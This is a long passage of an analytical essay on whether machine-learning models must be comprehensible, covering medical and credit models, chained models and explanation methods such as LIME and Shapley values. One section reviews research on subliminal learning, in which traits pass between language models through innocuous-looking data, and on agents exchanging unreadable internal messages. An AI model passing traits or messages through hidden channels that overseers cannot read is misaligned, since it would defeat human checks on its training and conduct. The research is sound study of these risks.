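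### What a requirement would rule out

The argument also assumes that people would lose good results if they had to understand every pattern. Rudin would deny this for most ordinary records, because she thinks a comprehensible model can usually match an opaque one. *Putting explainable AI in context* cites her view as one reply to London and reports London's answer that comprehensible models often take far longer to train. For recent pretrained networks, accuracy is probably a stronger reason than training time to resist a general requirement to understand patterns.

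A more accurate model may not lead to better care. Suppose an opaque model gives the right recommendation for 92% of patients and a comprehensible one for 90%. If doctors distrust the opaque model and wrongly overrule one in twenty of its correct recommendations, without correcting any of its mistakes, only about 87% of patients will get the right treatment. The comprehensible model would then be better for patients if doctors followed it. But doctors might also trust it too much, like the people in the experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues who overpriced an apartment because they followed a readable formula. A hospital can find out which model leads to better care by testing each one together with the doctors who use it, which fits London's general approach.

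### Scores that contain a choice of values

A test can only show that one action is better than another by some measure, and people may disagree about the measure. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall discussed IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. If such a program ranks treatments by how long patients are likely to live, its ranking puts a longer life ahead of a more comfortable one, though some patients would choose comfort. McDougall warned that if such judgements are fixed and hidden in the software, medicine could return to a time when doctors decided what was best for their patients.

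Even a yes-or-no prediction involves a choice like this. A pneumonia program that sends home everyone with less than a 2% risk of death will free more beds than one with a 1% threshold, but more of the people it sends home will die there. Accuracy tests cannot determine how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a free bed.

Defenders of opaque models have a good answer to part of this objection, since a hospital can publish what the model predicts and where it has set the threshold without explaining the weights. McDougall herself thought software could help patients if it let them state their own priorities. This answer is weaker for a model that learned from doctors' past decisions. If those doctors tended to offer older patients less treatment, the model may do the same, and nobody will have written that preference down.

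### Models that can tell race from an X-ray

In 2022 Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, and her colleagues reported that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. Human experts often could not do this. The networks still could when the researchers cropped the images or added noise. Obvious explanations didn't account for the result. For example, body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55.

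This case is difficult both for people who want experts to review patterns before anyone acts on them and for people who rely on tests. A radiologist could look at the same X-rays as a diagnostic network without knowing that race was visible in them. The network might also diagnose disease differently by race, and a hospital that doesn't record race could not test for this.

The networks that Gichoya and colleagues built for this purpose show only that the information is in the images. A network that diagnoses pneumonia may or may not use it. Gambhir and colleagues make the general point that information researchers find inside a network may have no effect on its output. In 2023, Ben Glocker and colleagues investigated this in networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. Error rates differed between groups, but the differences partly disappeared once the researchers corrected for differences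 in the groups' make-up and in how common the diseases were. Some of the apparent unfairness therefore came from how the test records were composed.

William Lotter found another part of the explanation in 2024. The settings used to take and process X-rays affected the networks' predictions of race. When Lotter adjusted for differences in these settings, a diagnostic model's known tendency to miss disease more often in some groups shrank. Lotter had to work out some of what the network was responding to, but didn't have to make the whole network comprehensible.

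In the most important later study for this argument, also from 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that diagnostic networks do use demographic information as a shortcut. Developers could correct the resulting unfairness on records like the training data, but the correction often failed at new hospitals. The models that stayed fairest there tended to contain less demographic information. A hospital could therefore learn something about how a model would behave on new patients by examining what information it contained, even though tests at the original hospital had not revealed this. The hospital still could not read the model as it would a rule list, but this partial knowledge can evidently be useful alongside good tests.

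### Whether algorithms should meet a higher standard than people

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often expect more of algorithms than of people. Judges and doctors can't observe how their own brains reach a decision, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask people to choose between two photographs, secretly hand them the one they rejected, and ask why they chose it. Many don't notice the switch and give reasons for a choice they didn't make.

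Zerilli and colleagues thought that algorithms' decisions still need justification, but of the kind people give each other, in terms of beliefs, goals and reasons. A judge can justify a sentence by citing the defendant's record without describing neurons, so an explanation of a program's decision shouldn't have to describe its weights. Zerilli later observed in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explanations of deep networks often leave things out so that people can understand them. People's explanations of their own decisions are often incomplete for the same reason.

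Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard than people, using automated transport as an example. If a human driver goes through a stop sign, investigators can ask whether she was tired, drunk or looking at her phone. A car's vision program might miss the sign because of a few stickers that no human driver would notice. "It thought the road was clear" would be a good explanation of the kind we give for people, but engineers would need to know much more to prevent the same mistake.

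There are other reasons to treat algorithms differently. A doctor with a mistaken belief about asthma can harm only her own patients, but a model with the same fault could harm patients in a hundred hospitals on the same day. The doctors in those hospitals would probably have made different mistakes, and some of them would have noticed each other's. People can also respond to unexpected information, whereas a trained model, as Smart and colleagues point out, can't use a relevant fact its designers left out unless somebody retrains it.

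On the other hand, a model is much easier to test than a person. A researcher can give a model the same patient's record a thousand times and change one fact each time, whereas a doctor would remember the patient and get tired. So the opacity of human minds is a good reason not to demand complete explanations from algorithms, but it doesn't show that people and algorithms should face the same requirements. It is reasonable to ask for more testing of a model that will make the same decision about millions of people, and for more understanding of it where tests are likely to miss its mistakes.

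### How physicists decide what they need to understand

Particle physicists have begun to write rules of this kind. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) sorts the uses of machine learning in physics by what could go wrong if nobody understood the model.

People who make this argument think understanding is optional in fast simulation. To look for new particles, physicists have to know what their detector would record if there were none, so they simulate collisions. A full simulation takes one to ten seconds per collision, and an analysis may need billions. At one second each, a billion collisions would take a single processor more than 30 years. A neural network can imitate the simulation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Physicists can use the network without understanding how it works if they have checked that its collisions have the same statistical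 properties as those from the full simulation.

Physicists can also use an opaque network to pick out the collisions they want to study. If it finds only 60% of them and a better network would find 80%, they will need more data to reach the same conclusion. The conclusion will still be sound if they know the network's true success rate and allow for it. But if the network has learned a quirk of the simulated data that real data lack, it may do well in simulated tests and fail unpredictably in the experiment.

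Grosso and colleagues are stricter about programs that control an experiment. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million collisions a second, and a selection program has to decide almost immediately which ones to keep. Physicists can never recover the rest. They need to understand the overall selection well enough to know what they might be throwing away, though they don't need an explanation for each collision.

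Physicists are also stricter about programs that search for anything unusual. If a program reports a group of collisions that would almost never occur by chance under known physics, the cause could be a new particle or a faulty detector. Physicists can't tell which until they know what is unusual about the collisions, such as their energies or the part of the detector that recorded them.

Gambhir and colleagues, writing in the same series of reviews, are stricter. They say that physicists almost always need to connect a model to what they already know about physics, even when they use it only for fast simulation. For fast simulation, though, they accept that the network's calculations can stay opaque if physicists have established when and why its results can be trusted. Grosso and colleagues would require much the same checks, so the two papers differ less in practice than they seem to.

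Gambhir and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what to do with any explanation of a model. For example, a physicist would decide beforehand whether learning that a network relies mainly on a particle's mass would lead her to trust it more, correct it or discard it. If nothing she could learn would change what she does, she probably doesn't need the explanation. If she waits to decide until she has seen the explanation, she may find a reason to keep the network no matter what she learns.

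A hospital could use the same test, but it would often have less to check its model against. Physicists can compare a fast simulation with a slow one as many times as they like, but a hospital that sends a pneumonia patient home can't find out what would have happened if she had stayed.

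## Patterns used by other algorithms and not read by people

Another argument against requiring every pattern to be comprehensible is that many patterns are used only by downstream algorithms. Patterns have to be comprehensible so that people can read them, so the requirement, the argument goes, does not apply to patterns that no person reads. For example, a doctor who gets a prediction from an opaque model may want to know what lies behind it, but a program that takes the same prediction as an input has no use for an explanation.

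In 1992, the GTE researchers named programs among their three intended users, but still wanted people to be able to understand the patterns. *Knowledge Discovery Based on Neural Networks*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, also gives a broader definition that doesn't require this, under which any network that does its job well enough has discovered knowledge. Its strict definition adds the requirement that someone can put what the network has learned into a form people understand.

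In one of the overview's examples, researchers trained a network on 1,000 strings of symbols and then extracted the grammar it had learned as a diagram. The diagram classified all 65,535 test strings correctly, so it was knowledge in the strict sense. A program that only had to sort strings would gain nothing from the diagram if the network sorted them equally well. According to the downstream argument, such a program needs only knowledge in the broad sense. For patient care and investment, however, the overview predicted that people would doubt results they couldn't follow.

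### Where one model feeds another

Some of these programs work too fast for people to follow. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud filter at a European retail bank that scores about 4.2 million card payments a day and has 200 milliseconds for each. About 0.08% of the payments, or 3,400 a day, are fraudulent. The filter blocks some suspicious payments automatically and sends others to an analyst. If people spent five seconds checking each payment, the bank would need more than 700 people working eight-hour days.

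The inputs to a model may also come from another model. Credit analysts used to decide which facts to calculate from a customer's transactions, such as the number of late payments in the past year. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes how the digital bank Nubank replaced much of this work. One network turns a customer's transaction history into a list of numbers, known as learned features, and a second network combines them with ordinary facts about the customer to predict default. Nobody chose what these numbers should mean. The new model improved the bank's ranking of borrowers by 1.25% in relative terms, which would take a score of 0.800 to 0.810. Nubank uses it for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. *TREASURE* (2025) presents a similar model of Visa card payments that can supply learned features to more specialised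 programs, though Visa had not yet put it into full production.

Lenders also buy scores from other companies, and AI agents (language-model programs that carry out multi-step tasks) use each other's outputs as instructions or evidence. *A Start To End Machine Learning Approach To Maximize Scientific Throughput* (2025) similarly proposes running an X-ray laser with a chain of models, in which later models take the predictions of earlier ones as inputs.

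### What the receiving program needs

A downstream algorithm needs its input in a stable format. A risk expressed as a number between 0 and 1 must not later change to a percentage, and missing values need their own code. The pneumonia database had no such code and stored both normal and unmeasured heart rates as zero.

A lender also has to know which event the score predicts, over what period and for which people. A score is calibrated if the risks it gives match what happens, so that among applicants with a score of 8%, about eight in every 100 default. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) builds on a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that users with different costs can each treat a perfectly calibrated score as the true risk, and none of them could do better by adjusting it first. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains that separating prediction from decision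 in this way lets one model serve many users, who don't have to train a new one whenever their costs change.

The lender also needs to know the model's error rates, preferably for each group of applicants it serves, because calibration is not enough. If 6% of all applicants default, a model that gives every applicant a score of 6% is perfectly calibrated but does not help the lender decide whom to refuse.

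In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google complained in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that programs often pass each other predictions as bare numbers. They wanted each prediction to carry details of the model that produced it and of how to use it. Providing these details doesn't require a person to follow the model's calculations.

### A lender's threshold

Suppose a lender gains 1,000 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses 10,000 on every default. If p is an applicant's risk of default, the lender's expected profit from the loan is

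1,000 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p = 1,000 − 11,000p.

This is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. The lender buys calibrated risk scores from a supplier, and its program approves everyone who scores below that threshold.

Then the supplier retrains its model. Every score rises by a fifth, although the applicants' true risks and their ranking stay the same.

| True risk | Old score | New score | Expected profit | Old decision | New decision |
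|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.0% | 450 | Approve | Approve |
| 7% | 7% | 8.4% | 230 | Approve | Approve |
| 8% | 8% | 9.6% | 120 | Approve | Refuse |
| 9% | 9% | 10.8% | 10 | Approve | Refuse |
| 10% | 10% | 12.0% | −100 | Refuse | Refuse |

The program now refuses everyone whose true risk is above 1/13.2, or about 7.6%. If the true risks of the newly refused applicants are spread evenly between 7.6% and 9.1%, the lender gives up an average of about 83 on each of them, and they don't get loans they should have had.

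No measure of ranking will show this. The measure researchers used for the pneumonia models, for example, depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by 1.2 doesn't change it. The lender would find the problem if it compared scores with outcomes, because only about 5% of the borrowers with a score of 6% would default. But it might have to wait a year or more for those defaults. A quicker check would be to keep a file of past applicants, run each new version of the model on it and compare the scores. An engineer could see the rise in an afternoon without reading the model, though the comparison wouldn't show whether the old scores or the new ones were right.

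Correcting one model's output can harm another model that relies on it. Sculley and colleagues consider a model that takes a badly calibrated score as its input and has learned to compensate for it. Suppose the supplier's scores had always been a fifth too high, and the lender's program divided them by 1.2. If the supplier fixed its scores without telling anyone, the program would still divide them by 1.2 and would approve applicants with a true risk of up to 10.9%. The lender would expect to lose about 200 on each of the riskiest of them. Sculley and colleagues recommend that the receiver keep using a frozen copy of the old version until someone has checked the new one.

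Another possible remedy is a threshold that moves with the scores. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a fraud filter that regularly resets its threshold from the distribution of recent scores to keep the rate of false alarms within a set limit. A lender that always approved the 70% of applicants with the lowest scores would also be unaffected by the rise of a fifth in scores. But in a recession, when applicants' true risks might rise by a fifth, it would keep approving the same share and lose money on some of those loans. A moving threshold therefore suits a fraud team that can investigate only so many payments a day, but a lender whose profit depends on how many borrowers default needs a score with a fixed meaning.

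People who use a model can adapt when it changes. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical doctor who enters the same three facts as before and gets a different diagnosis because someone has updated the model. Doctors may do worse after an update, but they recover as they get used to the new version. A program with a fixed threshold will keep making the same mistake until somebody changes it.

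According to an order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on one of its scoring servers on 17 March 2022. The server then calculated some details about American borrowers, such as whether they had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, using a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models used these incorrect details and produced wrong scores. Equifax also sold some of the details to other companies, so the scores those companies calculated from them may have been wrong too.

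Equifax did not correct the error until 8 April. By its own count, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by 25 points or more. Lenders may have offered thousands of them worse terms. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, a summary of the case, attributes the wrong scores to test code on a live server. Equifax had to pay a $15 million penalty for this and for mishandling consumers' complaints about errors in their files. Reading the scoring models would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the data fed into them. Comparing the same people's scores before and after the change probably would have revealed it.

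### Errors that spread

A specification protects only the users whom the supplier knows about. Sculley and colleagues warned in 2015 of "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. For example, an insurer might store its accident scores in a shared database, where another team uses them to decide who gets a loan offer. If the insurer later changes the scores, it won't know that it has also changed who gets an offer. Sculley and colleagues recommended restricting access to such outputs or making users sign a service agreement.

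They also described engineers stacking models. A team that has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem may train a second model to correct the first one's output, and later a third to correct the second. The corrections fit the first model's mistakes, so improving the first model can make the final output worse. Models can also affect each other without being directly connected. If two investment companies use programs to predict share prices, a fault in one program changes what that company buys, which changes the prices the other program learns from. Neither company supplies the other, so no agreement between supplier and user covers this case.

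A chain of ten models that are each right 98% of the time is right only 82% of the time, if their mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the result. Real chains may do better or worse. *A Start To End Machine Learning Approach To Maximize Scientific Throughput* warns that later models can magnify earlier errors, and recommends testing every stage and then the whole chain before anyone uses it.

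Tests of short chains can make longer chains look safer than they are. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) studied language models that make a series of calls to other programs. In chains of four calls, six of the seven errors made by the model Llama 3.3 70B came at the last step, so they had no later steps to affect. Its errors clearly spread only in chains of six calls. A newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 steps, so the danger also depends a lot on the model.

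*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI programs that review scientific papers, measured how errors spread through its processing steps. The error rate at a later step, which evaluates exchanges between reviewers and authors, rose from 31.4% to 47.5% when earlier steps had gone wrong. But because the earlier steps were usually right, only 15.7% of the later errors, counted by words, occurred in such cases. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore work on the later step first here.

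*AI Supply Chains* (2025) analyses what happens when one company adapts a model that another built to satisfy a constraint such as fairness between groups. The adapted model may not satisfy the constraint, and may even reverse it. A lender that adapts a supplier's model therefore can't rely on the supplier's fairness tests and has to test its own final decisions.

Comprehensible models would help engineers find which link had failed, but would not prevent most of these problems. A person might be able to read each of ten short rule lists but not predict what the ten would do together. Undeclared users cause trouble whether or not anyone can read the score they use.

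### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger problem in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They found that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out a typical experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
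2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training, the student often names the teacher's preferred animal in more of its answers. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves.

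Nief and colleagues nevertheless considered the effect fragile. When they removed the standard introductory instruction that the student had seen during training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. They also found the effect only when they used LoRA, a common method that saves computing power by training a small add-on to the student. It disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after adjusting all the weights, in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. It also found the effect between different models, which Cloud and colleagues had not. When the teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, the student's preference was stronger than every comparison student's in 97% of training runs, and the typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. Between models with different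 architectures, this happened in 14% of runs, still far more than by chance, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. The strongest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to use language, so they may overstate the danger in ordinary use.

These papers probably disagree because their models and training methods differ. Subliminal learning is real, but its strength is hard to predict for a given pair of models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers observe it most consistently when both models come from the same original model, though a trait can also pass between different models if the training questions cover a wide range of topics.

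Tang and colleagues tested what carries the trait by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in its answers. The random numbers still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in a family of models called OLMo. The frequencies therefore carry some of the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation of how the student picks it up. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal calculations can push its behaviour in one direction, such as towards cats. A student that learns to imitate a steered teacher also learns the vector.

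The same thing can happen with data that people could read and check without finding anything wrong. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, used teacher models with favourite animals to generate solutions to school maths problems. They removed every solution with a wrong answer or a mention of the animal, then trained student models on the rest. The average chance that a student would name the animal rose by 3.3 percentage points across five models, and by 13.3 points in one of them.

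This is a serious problem for the claim that a downstream algorithm needs only a specification. The number sequences fully met their specification, which asked for three-digit numbers with separators, and the students received nothing else. It is an equally serious problem for anyone who wants people to read what passes between models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, say that standard checks of the training data would miss the hidden signal. They found that the changes such data would make to a model's weights correlate with the teacher's steering vector, so a program might eventually screen the data.

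In the meantime, developers can limit what the student learns. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised students for moving away from the original model's predictions, most heavily at the start of training. On the maths problems, this cut the average increase in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the students' improvement in maths fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. On number sequences, the increase fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. Developers can also test the student's behaviour directly if they know which traits to look for.

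Subliminal learning requires the receiving model to train on the sender's output. The lender's program in the example above only compares a score with 1/11, so it can't acquire a trait this way. If the lender trained its own model to imitate the supplier's scores, the lender would have more reason to worry, although most experiments so far have used language models.

AI agents may also start to exchange messages that nobody can read. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) gave two copies of a small language model different halves of the evidence for a question. When one copy sent the other a compressed version of its internal calculations, the second copy's answers were exactly right 25.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% with the longest text messages. It also began its answer after 48 milliseconds instead of 410. However, *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026)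 reports that agents in deployed systems still communicate through text, and cites a controlled study in which internal messages matched text but never outperformed it. For now, developers would gain little by giving up readable messages and would lose a record that helps them trace mistakes.

### Which links need a human reader

A person may still need to read a pattern even if only a program uses it. The downstream argument is right that a program doesn't need to understand its inputs, but people who never read a pattern can benefit when someone else does. The pneumonia patients with asthma were safer because researchers had read the rule that would have sent them home.

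Most chains of models also end in an action that affects someone. The bank's fraud filter may block a customer's card at a supermarket till, and the insurer's accident score may lead a lender to refuse somebody a loan. Exceptions include the X-ray laser and the query optimiser that speeds up database searches. In those cases, a mistake wastes time or data, and engineers can often check the fast result against a slower method.

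A specification is enough for a link inside a chain if somebody can state what a correct output would be and check it regularly. The supplier's score meets this condition because the lender can eventually compare it with actual defaults, so the lender can set its threshold without reading the supplier's weights. But a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it fits the use. The pneumonia network could have supplied another program with a well-calibrated score, in a stable format and with known error rates. If that program had used the score to choose patients for home treatment, it would still have sent home people with asthma, because the score predicted deaths under usual hospital care. A person who knew what the score predicted and how it was being used could notice this mismatch, which neither program could detect.

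| Link | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Fast simulation or database search passed to another program | A specification, with checks against a slower method |
| Bought-in score passed to a lender's program | A specification, and a person who checks that the score's meaning fits its use |
| One model's output used to train another | Tests of the trained model and limits on its training, because reading the data isn't enough |
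| Message from one AI agent to another | A specification, and a readable record in case something goes wrong |
| Final output that leads to a refusal or a blocked card | A person who can follow what led to it |

The last step in a chain of algorithms can also require people to understand earlier steps. If a lender refuses an applicant mainly because of an insurer's accident score, its staff can tell her that the score was too high, but not which facts raised it. Someone must be able to understand the insurer's pattern as well, and the EU's highest court has ruled that a score bought from another company can itself count as the decision. If the accident score is one of forty inputs and barely affects the result, a specification of the score is probably enough.

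Learned features don't fit neatly into this scheme. Nubank trains its two networks together, so the numbers that pass between them have no fixed meaning and may all change when the bank retrains the pair. It makes more sense to treat the networks as a single opaque pattern and ask whether anyone can follow how a customer's transactions led to the final score.

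## Explanations produced after an opaque model is built

A lender can keep the opaque network that predicts defaults most accurately and use a second program to explain its output in a form staff can read. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. The 1996 definition of knowledge discovery seems to allow it, because it required only that patterns be "ultimately understandable", and post-processing could count towards that. But the explanation comes from a different program than the one that makes the decisions, so it can be incomplete or wrong.

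### Growing a tree that imitates the network

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik wrote a program called TREPAN, which makes a neural network easier to follow by growing a decision tree that imitates it. TREPAN ignores the weights and only asks the network for answers:

1. TREPAN takes the training records and replaces each recorded outcome with the network's prediction.
2. It looks for the test that best separates the applicants the network would accept from those it would refuse. This can be a single condition, such as an income below some threshold, or a requirement that at least two of three conditions hold.
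3. After several tests, only a few records may be left on each branch. TREPAN then invents more applicants who fit that branch and asks the network about them.
4. It extends the tree where this will most improve its agreement with the network, and stops when the tree reaches a size that the user has chosen.

A program that learns a tree directly from the records runs out of examples as the branches divide. TREPAN has an advantage here because it can invent more applicants.

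The tree's fidelity is the share of new cases in which it agrees with the network, which is different from its accuracy. Suppose the network classifies 90 of 100 borrowers correctly and the tree agrees with it on 92. The tree could be correct on as few as 82 borrowers, if the network was right in all eight disagreements, or as many as 98, if the network was wrong in all eight. The lender therefore also has to check the tree against actual defaults.

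If the tree is accurate enough, the lender can use it instead of the network to make decisions. The tree then meets the 1996 requirement, because people can understand the pattern the lender acts on. If the lender keeps the network because it is more accurate, its staff will be reading the tree while the lender uses the network to make decisions.

### Scoring each input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. A curve looks almost straight if you zoom in far enough, and LIME similarly assumes that a simple model can match a complex one for cases close to the one in question. For a refused applicant, it works roughly like this:

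1. LIME makes several thousand altered copies of her record, each with some of the facts changed.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real record and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance σ counts for 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance for only 2%.
4. It fits a linear model that uses only a few of the facts, choosing the points for each fact so as to minimise the weighted sum of (opaque model's output − linear model's output)².

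LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a linear model to the opaque model's outputs for altered copies of the input, and uses the linear model's weights as the explanation. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes how LIME removes words from a text and puts them back to see how the probabilities change. Ribeiro and his co-authors could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one by an image network took about ten minutes. If the opaque model's output is strongly nonlinear even among very similar inputs, no linear model will fit it well, though the user can measure how badly it fits the altered copies.

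Shapley values instead divide a prediction exactly among the inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way for partners to share what they earn together. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and missed payments, and predicts these risks of default:

| Invented applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Typical income, no missed payments | 10% |
| Low income, no missed payments | 16% |
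| Typical income, two missed payments | 18% |
| Low income, two missed payments | 34% |

An applicant with a low income and two missed payments has a risk 24 points above the typical applicant's. To divide the 24 points, we change the typical applicant into her one fact at a time. If we change income first, it adds 6 points (from 10 to 16), and the missed payments then add 18. If we change the missed payments first, they add 8 points and income then adds 16. The Shapley value of each input is its average over the two orders:

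income: (6 + 16) / 2 = 11 points

missed payments: (18 + 8) / 2 = 13 points

They add up to 24, as they always must. But with the 46 facts in the pneumonia records, there are about 70 trillion combinations to consider, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

The values can be exactly right and still mislead a reader. Someone who sees 11 points for income might expect a typical income to lower the applicant's risk to 23%. The table shows that it would fall to 18%, because low income and missed payments are much worse together than separately, which can't be seen from the averages. The values also depend on whom the lender compares her with. If it used a safer applicant with a risk of 5%, there would be 29 points to divide.

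### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation. To find one, a program searches for changed facts x′ that are as close as possible to the applicant's real facts x and for which the model gives the desired answer. If the lender in the table refuses everyone with a risk above 20%, the program has to

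minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 20%,

where f(x′) is the risk the model predicts for the changed facts.

The applicant in the table could get the loan with a typical income, which would lower her risk to 18%, or with no missed payments, which would lower it to 16%. To say which change is smaller, somebody has to decide how many pounds of income count as much as one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues point out that philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure the distance between possible situations. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account which facts a person can change. The applicant might find a better-paid job, but she can't undo her missed payments.

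Counterfactuals usually hold all other facts constant, which may be unrealistic. If the model also uses how long someone has been with their employer, a new job could raise the applicant's income but still leave her risk above 20%. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing related facts together in such cases.

A lender can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed facts, so it need not be an approximation. But it is correct only about that one comparison. The applicant can't infer that she would also get the loan with an income of £50,000, because an opaque model's predicted risk might rise again at higher incomes. She also doesn't learn whether the lender had good reason to refuse her, which matters if she wants to contest the decision.

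### Faithful to the model, true of the world

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. A faithful explanation can still give a false picture of the world. Wachter and colleagues imagine a woman who trusts a man more because he is a Capricorn. "If he had been born in March, she would not trust him" may be a good explanation of her belief, but star signs have nothing to do with honesty. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia network would presumably have shown that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. A doctor could have used that explanation to find the fault, or misread it as evidence that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

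Researchers can test an explanation method's faithfulness on models they already understand. Ribeiro and colleagues trained comprehensible models to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words from each review, so they knew which words mattered. The explanation method LIME identified more than 90% of those words. With an opaque model, researchers don't know which inputs matter, so it is harder to tell whether the method still works.

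Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect faithfulness would not be enough for science. Researchers in fields from neuroscience to economics now train an opaque model, explain it, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the brain or the economy. Oh and Jin object as follows:

1. To test a model's reliability, researchers compare its predictions with actual outcomes.
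2. To test an explanation's faithfulness, they compare it with the model.
3. Neither test uses any information about the mechanism that produces the outcomes.
4. So even a perfect result on both tests does not show that the model works in the same way as the thing it predicts.

In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the small markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. The explanations were faithful, because swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers helped only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

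In that case, tests at other hospitals exposed the problem. But suppose that sick patients everywhere also tend to lie in a different position for the X-ray. A model that uses their position and one that uses the appearance of their lungs would then make the same predictions on all the available records, and more records of this kind would not help tell the models apart. Researchers could look for a ward where everybody lies in the same position, but to think of that, they would need to know something about how hospitals take X-rays, which they could not learn from the model or its explanation.

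Oh and Jin think there would still be a gap between understanding a model and understanding what it predicts, even if the model were right about every possible case. A quartz clock and a pendulum clock can show the same time for years, but someone who learned exactly how the crystal and circuits work would still not know how the pendulum clock works. Scientists can narrow the gap by allowing only models that fit what they already know about causes, but Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge of causes then came from the scientists' assumptions.

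The argument seems sound, but it is not a reason to prefer comprehensible models. A short rule list shows exactly how the model makes its predictions, yet people who read the young-driver rule still don't know whether driving courses prevent crashes. The argument does matter for the 1996 definition, in which patterns were meant to help people understand the underlying data better. A post-hoc explanation helps people understand the model, and they need other evidence to learn the causes behind the data. A lender that only wants to predict defaults doesn't need to know those causes, and Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions.

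### Explanations that are sometimes wrong

Rudin doubts that people can rely on post-hoc explanations even to describe the model. She argued in 2018 that if an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. She thinks that if one explanation in ten is wrong, people can't trust the explanations or the model they are supposed to explain.

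Suppose a lender uses a neural network to decide 100,000 applications a year, and explains the decisions with a decision tree that agrees with the network 90% of the time. Staff can find the 10,000 cases in which the two disagree by comparing their outputs, but they will have no explanation to give those applicants. The 90,000 cases in which the outputs agree may be a bigger problem, because the tree could reject an applicant for her income when the network rejected her for her postcode, and comparing the outputs would not reveal this.

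In Rudin's example, ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them even after controlling for age and criminal record. Rudin replied that COMPAS might instead depend on age along a curve that ProPublica's model couldn't represent, so that race accounted for part of the age effect the model missed. Outsiders couldn't check this directly because the formula was secret.

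Her argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual doesn't have to be wrong anywhere, because it leaves out almost everything the model does. It can be exactly right about one applicant without being able to replace the model.

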